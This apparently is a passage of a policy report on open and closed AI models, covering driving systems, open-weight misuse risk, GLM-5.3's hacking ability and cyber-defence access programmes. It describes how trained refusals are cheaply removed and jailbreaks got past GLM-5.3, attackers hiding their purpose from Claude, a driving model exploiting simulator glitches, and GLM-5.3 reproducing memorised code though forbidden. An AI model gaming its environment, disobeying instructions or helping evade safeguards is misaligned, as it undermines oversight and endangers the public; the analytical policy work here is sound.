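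Even a perfect version of Tesla's statistic would measure the safety of the software and an attentive human together, not that of the software alone, which is what matters for Tesla's driverless taxis. Its new Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four crashes in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries occurred in tests with a driver. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without the distance driven. IIHS wants the regulator to make every company disclose its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

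### Open models for carmakers and hobbyists

Nvidia's Alpamayo is a family of open-weight driving models. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. It uses video from up to seven cameras to produce a path for the car and a written explanation of why the car should take it. Nvidia also publishes a simulator, training tools and driving data, and sells computers for running such models in cars.

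Nvidia at first offered Alpamayo for research and development. The whole family now comes under OpenMDW-1.1, a licence that lets a carmaker fine-tune a model, sell the result and keep its own changes private. Nvidia reports these results:

| Test | Alpamayo 2 Super | Alpamayo 1.5 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the real path over 6.4 seconds (lower is better) | 0.911 m | 0.916 m | None |
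| Reasoning about driving | 0.433 | 0.414 | GPT-5.5: 0.502 |
| Questions about driving videos | 79.2 | 74.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 64.1 |
| Driving in simulation | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | None |

Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of its predecessor but predicts paths hardly any better. The path score also overstates both models' ability, because it counts only the best of six attempts and a car has to choose one. In its launch announcement, Nvidia ranked Alpamayo 2 Super first on every driving benchmark it had evaluated, which seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5's lead in reasoning. All four tests use recordings or simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often a car built on Alpamayo would crash.

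The other main open project, openpilot, is driver-assistance software already in use on the road. It comes from comma.ai, an American company that makes its money from the device that runs the software. Owners connect the device to one of more than 300 supported car models, and it takes over much of the steering and speed control while they supervise. The code's MIT licence lets anyone change and sell it. More than 20,000 people use openpilot, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*.

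### How a large model teaches a small one

Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in most cars. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 68 GB, and the car needs a new decision many times a second. Nvidia therefore expects carmakers to run it in a data centre, where they can fine-tune it on recordings from their own fleets, and to distil it into a smaller model for the car.

comma.ai does something different. *openpilot 0.11* describes a model with 2 billion parameters that learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video to predict what the cameras will see next, given how the car steers and accelerates. It works as a simulator. The small driving model practises inside it, and the software deliberately disturbs the steering and speed so that the small model learns to recover. At each moment the large model also suggests the right action, and the small one learns to match it.

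Earlier versions of openpilot trained in a hand-coded simulator, which could not simulate large changes of speed and had visual glitches that the driving model learned to exploit. comma.ai expects less of this exploitation as long as the simulator is a larger model than the driving model. *Cutting-Edge 2025-2026 Papers & Developments* (kvynlim) reports road tests of the method from *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025). The system was engaged for 52.5% of the distance, compared with 48.1% for a model trained in the older type of simulator. This suggests that drivers trusted it slightly more, but it does not measure safety.

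### Work that can wait for the cloud

Closed models can still help with tasks that don't have to happen in a fraction of a second, such as simulation. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a closed Google model that generates interactive scenes, so Waymo can simulate events that its taxis rarely encounter.

Models can also help label driving footage. A carmaker might have a thousand clips of people stepping out from behind parked vans, and someone has to mark what the car should have noticed and why. Nvidia claims that Alpamayo can cut this work from months to days. GPT-5.5 may be better at it, given its reasoning score, but a carmaker would have to check whether OpenAI's terms allow training a driving model on its answers. Nvidia places no conditions on the use of Alpamayo's answers.

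A passenger who wants to change the destination or report a lost phone can wait a second or two for a reply, so a robotaxi company can use whichever cloud model handles conversation best. Route planning for a fleet can tolerate the same delay, so it can also use a cloud model, as long as the cars can carry on safely if the connection fails.

In 2023, Google and American Airlines combined closed and open tools in route planning to try to reduce contrails, the trails of ice cloud that form behind aircraft and warm the climate. Pilots on 70 flights changed altitude to avoid air where contrails were likely to form, using forecasts from Google's own AI cross-checked against open-source software from Breakthrough Energy, a climate organisation. Google then examined satellite images and found 54% fewer contrails than on comparable flights. The flights that avoided contrails burned 2% more fuel.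 The trial was small, and Google assessed its own forecasts.

### What approval rules require

Vehicle rules, like those for medical devices, apply to the finished product and its manufacturer, whether or not the model's weights are public. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate and demand recalls afterwards. Some states also require permits for driverless cars.

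Tesla's European application shows how neural networks can be hard to regulate under existing rules. UN Regulation 171 limits what driver-assistance systems may do and when. Tesla argues that its model chooses a path by weighing probabilities and so cannot fit rules written for fixed responses. It asked for five exemptions, including one that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. EU law allows such exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require.

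As evidence, Tesla submitted its fleet statistics, more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, and 793,000 miles by its own test drivers with no collision that it attributed to the system. By July 2026 the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had approved the system, according to EVWire (2026). Tesla then reported no collisions in 26 million motorway miles in those countries. Manually driven Teslas there would be expected to have between eight and nine over the same distance. This is encouraging, but again drivers chose when to use the system, and zecar advises caution until someone outside Tesla has checked the data.

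A carmaker that built a similar system on Alpamayo would be subject to the same rules, because its model would also be a neural network. It could not rely on Nvidia's test results either, because the small model in the car would behave differently from the large one that Nvidia tested. Alpamayo's written explanations might help engineers find faults, but a model's stated reason for braking is not always the actual cause.

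European rules also require manufacturers to track software versions and check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. That is easier for a carmaker that holds the weights than for one that relies on a supplier's closed model.

### Who answers for a crash

Suppose a carmaker fine-tunes Alpamayo, distils it and sells a car that later hits a cyclist. If the system is Level 2, the driver must supervise it and may be at fault, but the manufacturer may also be liable. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash that involved its older Autopilot system, although the driver had taken his eyes off the road. If the car were driverless, claims would mainly be against the companies that built and operated it.

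Among the companies, the carmaker is the most exposed to liability, because it chose the model, changed it, tested it and sold the car. New EU liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defective components, including free ones. The rules exempt free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. Nvidia might not qualify for this exemption, because it gives Alpamayo away while selling the computers that run it, but it could still argue that the defect came from the carmaker's changes. In the United States, a component supplier is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in designing the final product.

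The licence affects how the carmaker and the model's developer split the cost of compensation more than it affects the injured cyclist. Open licences normally exclude any warranty, so a carmaker that pays compensation would struggle to recover the money from an open model's developer, such as Nvidia. The supplier of a closed model might agree to share the cost, but would charge for the risk. A carmaker that uses a free model therefore has to pay for its own testing and insurance to cover that risk.

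With openpilot, the owner modifies the car. comma.ai describes the software as a research project and tells users they are responsible for obeying the law. This arrangement dates from 2016, when the US regulator asked the company for safety information about a self-driving kit it planned to sell. The company cancelled the kit and published the code soon afterwards. Anyone can now publish a modified version, including one that no longer checks whether the driver is watching the road. If that version caused a crash, a court might blame the driver, comma.ai or the person who changed the code. The car's manufacturer would have a strong argument that the fault was not in the car it sold.

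## How much misuse risk do open weights add?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the safeguards around it stop working, and nobody can restore them. In August 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which builds cyberattacks about as well as a model that Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in April. How much harm has followed is much less clear, partly because developers have no records of how self-hosted models are used. In biology, tests of 2025 models found little added risk, but those models are now old, and the worst outcome would be far more serious than that of a cyberattack.

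### Which safeguards survive

Some of a closed model's safeguards are in its weights, and others are in the service around it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable the safeguards outside them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
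| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | The developer's service | They do not reach anyone who self-hosts |
| Trained refusals | The weights | They come with the files, but users can remove them |
| Ignorance of dangerous subjects, from filtered training data | The weights | Users can undo it, but with more effort |

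A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter and monitor customers' requests. This protects the public only from people who choose that host, and an attacker can look for a host with few checks or rent hardware and run the model on it.

Refusals are a learned behaviour, so further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models modified for this purpose. They think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them slow and expensive.

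A developer cannot reverse the release of open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for all users. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a better version or ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could share them.

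Each copy can also pass through several developers in different countries. One of them could add a hidden fault, and people who use the model later may not know who changed what. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and launched it on 14 August 2026. It considered the model good enough at finding flaws to justify delaying the release of the weights by two weeks. During that time it tested the model, strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

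Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. The delay gave its partners a short head start on fixing flaws but could not make the screening or monitoring last.

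OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a more permanent approach, requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. Such models also compete with the access that OpenAI sells.

Three organisations tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks (exploits) on Chrome. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own scores. The other results are in Vonk (2026), *Open weights, no brakes*, by a blogger who usually argues for running models locally.

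| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Z.ai's own overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI, 17 September | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial success | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic, 29 September | Attempts that produced a complete exploit | 50 of 410 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |

GLM-5.3 looks much closer to the frontier in Anthropic's result than in Z.ai's or CAISI's, mainly because Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, while the other two compared it with newer models. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models, which is consistent with Anthropic's result.

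Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 56 successes. Anthropic also tested the models on 100 harder tasks that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all of them. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes alone are weak evidence for that, but other tests also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

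The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The model had to break into simulated networks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress in December 2025 with GPT-5.2.

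Irregular also found that some scores are less trustworthy because models remember code from training. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models do this too, so the problem affects all such tests. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

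### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". The unmodified model refuses openly harmful requests, but in simulated tests, simple methods got past its refusals in a clear majority of attempts, and one method worked every time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

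This comparison reflects differences in access to the models as well as in the quality of their training. Vonk notes that some of the methods require control that Claude's API does not give customers. Attackers face that restriction in practice, but it does not show that Anthropic trained its model to refuse more reliably.

Anthropic also made a modified copy of GLM-5.3. The original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, but the copy refused very few while doing just as well on science questions. The modification cost a few thousand dollars in computing, far less than training a model. Other people had put modified versions online within days of GLM-5.3's release.

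Anthropic's criticism is compatible with Z.ai's two weeks of safety work, which may have improved refusals that users could still remove. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress that users could remove them. It competes with Z.ai, which sells a cheaper model, and its report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI and the Japanese institute, which have no models to sell, support Anthropic's claim about GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI had also found in July that users who hosted GLM-5.2 themselves could get around its safeguards.

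### What does the model add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six questions for estimating the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. They found that existing research could not answer these questions for most kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. The table applies the questions to one threat, a criminal group using a publicly known browser flaw to attack people.

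| Question | Answer for this threat |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | The group builds an exploit and steals data from organisations that have not updated their browsers. |
| What is the risk without open-weight models? | Experts write exploits by hand. Other criminals buy them or try to misuse a closed model. |
| What defences already exist? | Browsers update automatically, and organisations watch for intruders and limit what one hijacked computer can reach. |
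| What does the open-weight model add? | It makes exploits faster and cheaper to build, with no developer watching. |
| How easily can defences adapt? | Organisations can install updates faster, but some systems are hard to change. |
| What is uncertain? | Nobody knows how many criminals lacked only this ability. |

Criminals did not need GLM-5.3 to find flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without advanced models. The security company Aisle said in June that its own AI system had beaten Mythos in several tests, though it has an interest in saying so. But the group in this example starts with a publicly known flaw and needs a working exploit.

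GLM-5.3 probably adds more risk here. In one of Anthropic's trials, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's API prices, the run would have cost $20.40. This suggests that an expert could work on many flaws at once, but one success by professionals who knew how to direct the model does not show that a beginner could do the same.

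The value of that speed depends on what attackers could do before. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 organisations and half of those still exposed install the update every seven days. After t days, the number still exposed is

10,000 × (1/2)^(t/7)

If the open-weight model lets the group attack after one day, about 9,100 organisations are still exposed. The model's contribution depends on how long the group would otherwise have taken:

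| Time needed without the open-weight model | Exposed at that point | Extra exposure from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2,500 | 6,600 |
| 3 days | 7,400 | 1,700 |
| 1 day | 9,100 | None |

These figures are invented, and not every exposed organisation becomes a victim. The figures show why people who agree about GLM-5.3's ability can disagree about its marginal risk. Someone who thinks criminals can easily misuse closed models will choose the last row, while someone who trusts those models' safeguards will choose the first.

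Defenders can reduce the extra exposure by updating faster. If the group becomes 14 times faster, organisations would have to update 14 times faster too to keep the number exposed to it at 2,500. The number without the update would then have to halve every 12 hours. A browser maker might manage that with automatic updates, but a hospital that has to test every change to its equipment probably could not. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

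Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate on strengthening their own and companies' systems, because keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". That is good advice about models that are already public, but a weaker argument for publishing the next one immediately, since a delay of a few months would still give slow organisations time to update their systems.

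The added risk also depends on the attacker's resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify the attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money, equipment and time, before testing a model. An intelligence agency already employs people who can build exploits, so GLM-5.3 mostly saves it time. A lone beginner might struggle to run the model, because its weights fill 141 files and require data-centre hardware. An organised criminal group with some money and technical skill probably gains the most.

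Such a group may benefit more from help throughout an attack than from a single exploit. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime. Criminals have to break in, stay hidden, move through the network and get paid, and a private AI agent could help with several of these steps. If Saxe is right, a test of one skill, even a difficult one, understates the marginal risk.

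### What the absence of reported attacks can show

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) describes Nathan Lambert's 6 October reply to Anthropic's warning. He argued that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. Lambert has helped build open models at Ai2, so he also has a stake in the debate.

His observation is evidence against an immediate wave of easily recognised attacks, but much weaker evidence that criminals are not using the model. An investigator who finds malicious code on a victim's computer usually cannot tell which model wrote it, and Z.ai has no record of how people use the model on their own machines. Victims may also keep quiet, and investigations can take months.

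Suppose that each serious attack with GLM-5.3 had a 5% chance of being publicly traced to the model by 6 October. The chance of no public case after n independent attacks is then 0.95^n, which is 60% for ten attacks and about 5% for sixty. On these assumptions, the lack of a public case makes sixty attacks unlikely but is only weak evidence against ten. If each attack had only a 1% chance of being traced, all sixty would go untraced more than half the time.

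Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, before GLM-5.3 appeared, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could use GLM-5.2 for hacking. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack came before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The finding does not establish that the attackers used open weights at all, because an open-source agent is software that directs a model, and that model can be closed.

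Later in October, which some people called "Black October", a rush of critical software flaws became public, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service that stores companies' code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this period as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert cautioned that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts, so they are a poor indicator of new harm.

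These events make his earlier argument less reassuring, but they do not show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. A published flaw may have been found by a defender using a closed model, and publication often means that a fix is available. Showing that GLM-5.3 was responsible would require evidence linking it to a particular attack, such as files from a server seized by police.

Open-weight image models have a much clearer record of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find the images and the places where offenders share the modified models. The lack of similar evidence for hacking may mean that there is less harm or that the harm is harder to trace.

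### What monitoring of closed models catches

Most well-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models, largely because their developers keep logs. Counting the cases is therefore a poor way to compare the risks of open and closed models.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal also used Claude to help choose which data to take and how much money to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Monitoring allowed Anthropic to ban the accounts, but only after many organisations had lost data. Anthropic also built new tools to detect similar behaviour.

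That November, Anthropic reported a more ambitious case. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers had hidden their purpose from the model, so its refusals did not stop them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the targets. It published few technical details, so its account is hard for outsiders to check.

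With a self-hosted model, nobody could have taken any of these steps. The attackers could have continued after their first mistakes, and the targets might have learned of the attack much later or never. But the group still got into several targets with a closed model, so the safeguards reduced the harm without preventing it.

Monitoring is also less effective when each request looks harmless. If Alibaba could distil Claude on a large scale for three months, as Anthropic alleges, criminals operating on a smaller scale can probably go unnoticed too. Anthropic's published cases include only the misuse it found, and nobody outside the company can estimate how much it missed.

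Banning someone from a closed model also becomes less useful as open-weight models improve. In 2025, a criminal who lost access to Claude had to use a much weaker open model. By late 2026, the same person could switch to GLM-5.3, which is only a few months behind. The safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public best before open-weight models catch up.

### Biology

Fewer people want to make a biological weapon than want to steal money, but one success could kill a very large number of people, and governments cannot protect a population as quickly as developers can patch software. Even a large increase in a very small risk would probably produce no incidents for years, so the absence of attacks is less informative here and evidence has to come from tests.

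OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case misuse risk of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological tasks, as a well-resourced attacker might. Testing only the original version would have shown how well it refused, but refusals matter little after release because attackers can train them away.

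The modified gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open-weight models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the model. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind o3, according to Zhang, and other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, did about as well.

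This was a more demanding test than most developers perform, though OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release. It also shows a weakness in using marginal risk to make decisions. If each new open-weight model raises the risk by 3%, a developer can reasonably call every increase small. But after ten releases the risk is 34% higher (1.03^10 = 1.34), and nobody has decided to accept that total. Developers would avoid this problem by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest alternative.

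Scores on written tests may also overstate what people can do in a laboratory. In a trial published by the research group Active Site in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work relevant to making viruses. About 5% of those with access to leading models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

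Those models are now well over a year old. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open-weight models have since matched much newer Claude models on general tests. General scores do not measure biological ability, but they are a good reason not to rely on the reassuring results from 2025. Zhang also quotes AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

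### Does filtering the training data last?

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats but no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on dangerous material, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards.

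Filtering can resist tampering better than refusals because the user has to add missing knowledge to the model instead of changing how it uses the knowledge it has. Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. This matters more now that models routinely search the internet and read long documents. Someone who already has the right documents may need only a model that reasons well. Anthropic's distillation experiments also suggest this, since general reasoning carried over to dangerous work.

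Later evidence on whether the protection from filtering lasts is mixed. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science from the training data can give durable protection, but removing a narrow topic does not. They also cite OpenAI's finding that filtering was not effective in gpt-oss. The details of the filter seem to matter a lot, and developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

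Evo 2, a genome model, is a partial test of how long such gaps last, because its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Black and colleagues reported in November 2025 that further training restored some of the missing ability. The restored model was only slightly better than chance at one important task, so the exclusion still made misuse harder, though a more capable model might recover more.

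The *Deep Ignorance* results also may not hold for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, over 45 times as many as the models in that study, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

Filtering is less promising against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws partly so that people could fix them, and a model without that knowledge would be little use to a security team. In biology, a developer can remove more before most users notice. Researchers who work on vaccines or dangerous viruses would lose a useful tool, but they could still get vetted access to a closed model with that knowledge. The public benefits from filtering only if the developers of all the strongest open-weight models do it, since an attacker can choose whichever model has the most dangerous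 knowledge.

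## How do open and closed models help cyber defenders?

Closed models can give defenders a new ability before most attackers have it, because the developer decides who gets access. In 2026 about 200 organisations had three to five months to find and repair flaws before the release of an open-weight model with similar hacking ability. Open-weight models help mainly when a security team cannot send its data to another company or when a closed model refuses the work.

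### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic released it in stages rather than putting it on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names eleven partners that got the model first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the programme was also a way to win customers.

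One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

An update from 22 May with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders could not check most of these at the time, because the industry usually keeps a new flaw secret for up to 90 days so that users can install a fix first. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, reported finding 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla reported fixing 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

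Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its count of serious flaws in them shrinks at every stage:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People had reviewed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
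| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of almost a third of the real ones. (The 530 include about 175 that maintainers had agreed to receive without a human review.)

Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic says that many reports were recent and that it probably missed some fixes. But it also says that maintainers, who are often volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down. It reports that fixes took two weeks on average, but the typical wait may be longer because that average probably leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

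Companies fixing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. For much of this work, having too few people to make repairs seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lacking access to the strongest model.

### Who gets vetted access

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says they included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, which the original group had mostly lacked. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had called that group "elite and limited" and noted that it excluded OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

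A fix to a widely used product protects everyone who installs it, so just 200 well-chosen organisations can help a very large number of people. But they cannot repair software that other organisations wrote for their own use. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Staged access also has commercial effects, because partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got the model before many of their competitors.

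OpenAI runs Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the two tiers OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for testing exploits and more advanced research. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2% for the Blue version of Sol and 1.5% for the ordinary version.

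Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, probably because OpenAI had trained Sol itself to refuse them. A defender who needs help with such work has to qualify for Red or buy from a company that has. OpenAI lets members such as IBM and Cisco build the models into security products and services, so their customers get some of the benefit.

### The head-start argument

The security case for keeping the most capable models closed, at least at first, has three premises:

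1. A closed model reaches a dangerous ability before any open-weight model does.
2. Defenders get to use that ability before attackers do.
3. Suppliers repair the flaws, and users install the repairs, before an open-weight model catches up.

AISI calls the resulting window "preparation time". The events of 2026 are a reasonable test of the argument.

Closed models had strong cyber capabilities before open ones did. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, after some partners had already been using it for several weeks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits, around 28 August, 143 days after the announcement. Anthropic seems to have expected a longer gap, since it predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The gap in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, may have been much shorter.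 By 1 July, SecureWorld's *Alert* was reporting that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only 70 days after Anthropic's announcement, had matched Mythos at finding bugs.

It is less clear that only defenders had this level of hacking ability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Sceptics point out that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This could mean either that its safeguards mostly worked or that the ability was less dangerous than Anthropic feared.

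Access to a model also does not guarantee that defenders can use it. In September, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a server, but a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on the systems its patients depend on.

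The premise about repairs is the weakest. Suppose that people take four weeks to confirm and report a flaw, and that maintainers fix it in Anthropic's average of two weeks. Suppose also that half of the users still exposed install the fix every 7 days, or every 30 days for equipment that is hard to update. Everything here except the two-week repair is invented, but the results show which flaws the head start could cover:

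| Defenders find the flaw | Fix is ready | Exposed on 28 August, fast updates | Exposed on 28 August, slow updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 19 May | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 June | 14 July | 1% | 35% |
| 1 July | 12 August | 21% | 69% |
| 1 August | 12 September | 100% | 100% |

A browser maker that started in April had enough time to patch its flaws, but a water company that joined in June and depends on slow-updating equipment probably did not, even if it found them on the first day. SecureWorld quotes a specialist who warns that cameras, door controls and building systems rarely get patches.

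The calculation also assumes that there is no queue, but on 22 May Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to report. If maintainers had kept patching at the average pace of the first 45 days, they would have fixed about 240 of the 530 reported flaws by 28 August.

Patching did speed up, at least for large projects. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel's maintainers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He did not say how many of these were found with Mythos Preview. At that point, in early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

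Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It blamed hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the NCSC's explanation also covers closed models, since resellers provide access to those. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

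The head start was never likely to solve this problem, because finding unknown flaws does not help an organisation that has not fixed the known ones. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicted that Glasswing would give well-resourced defenders a temporary advantage, which seems about right.

### The Hugging Face incident

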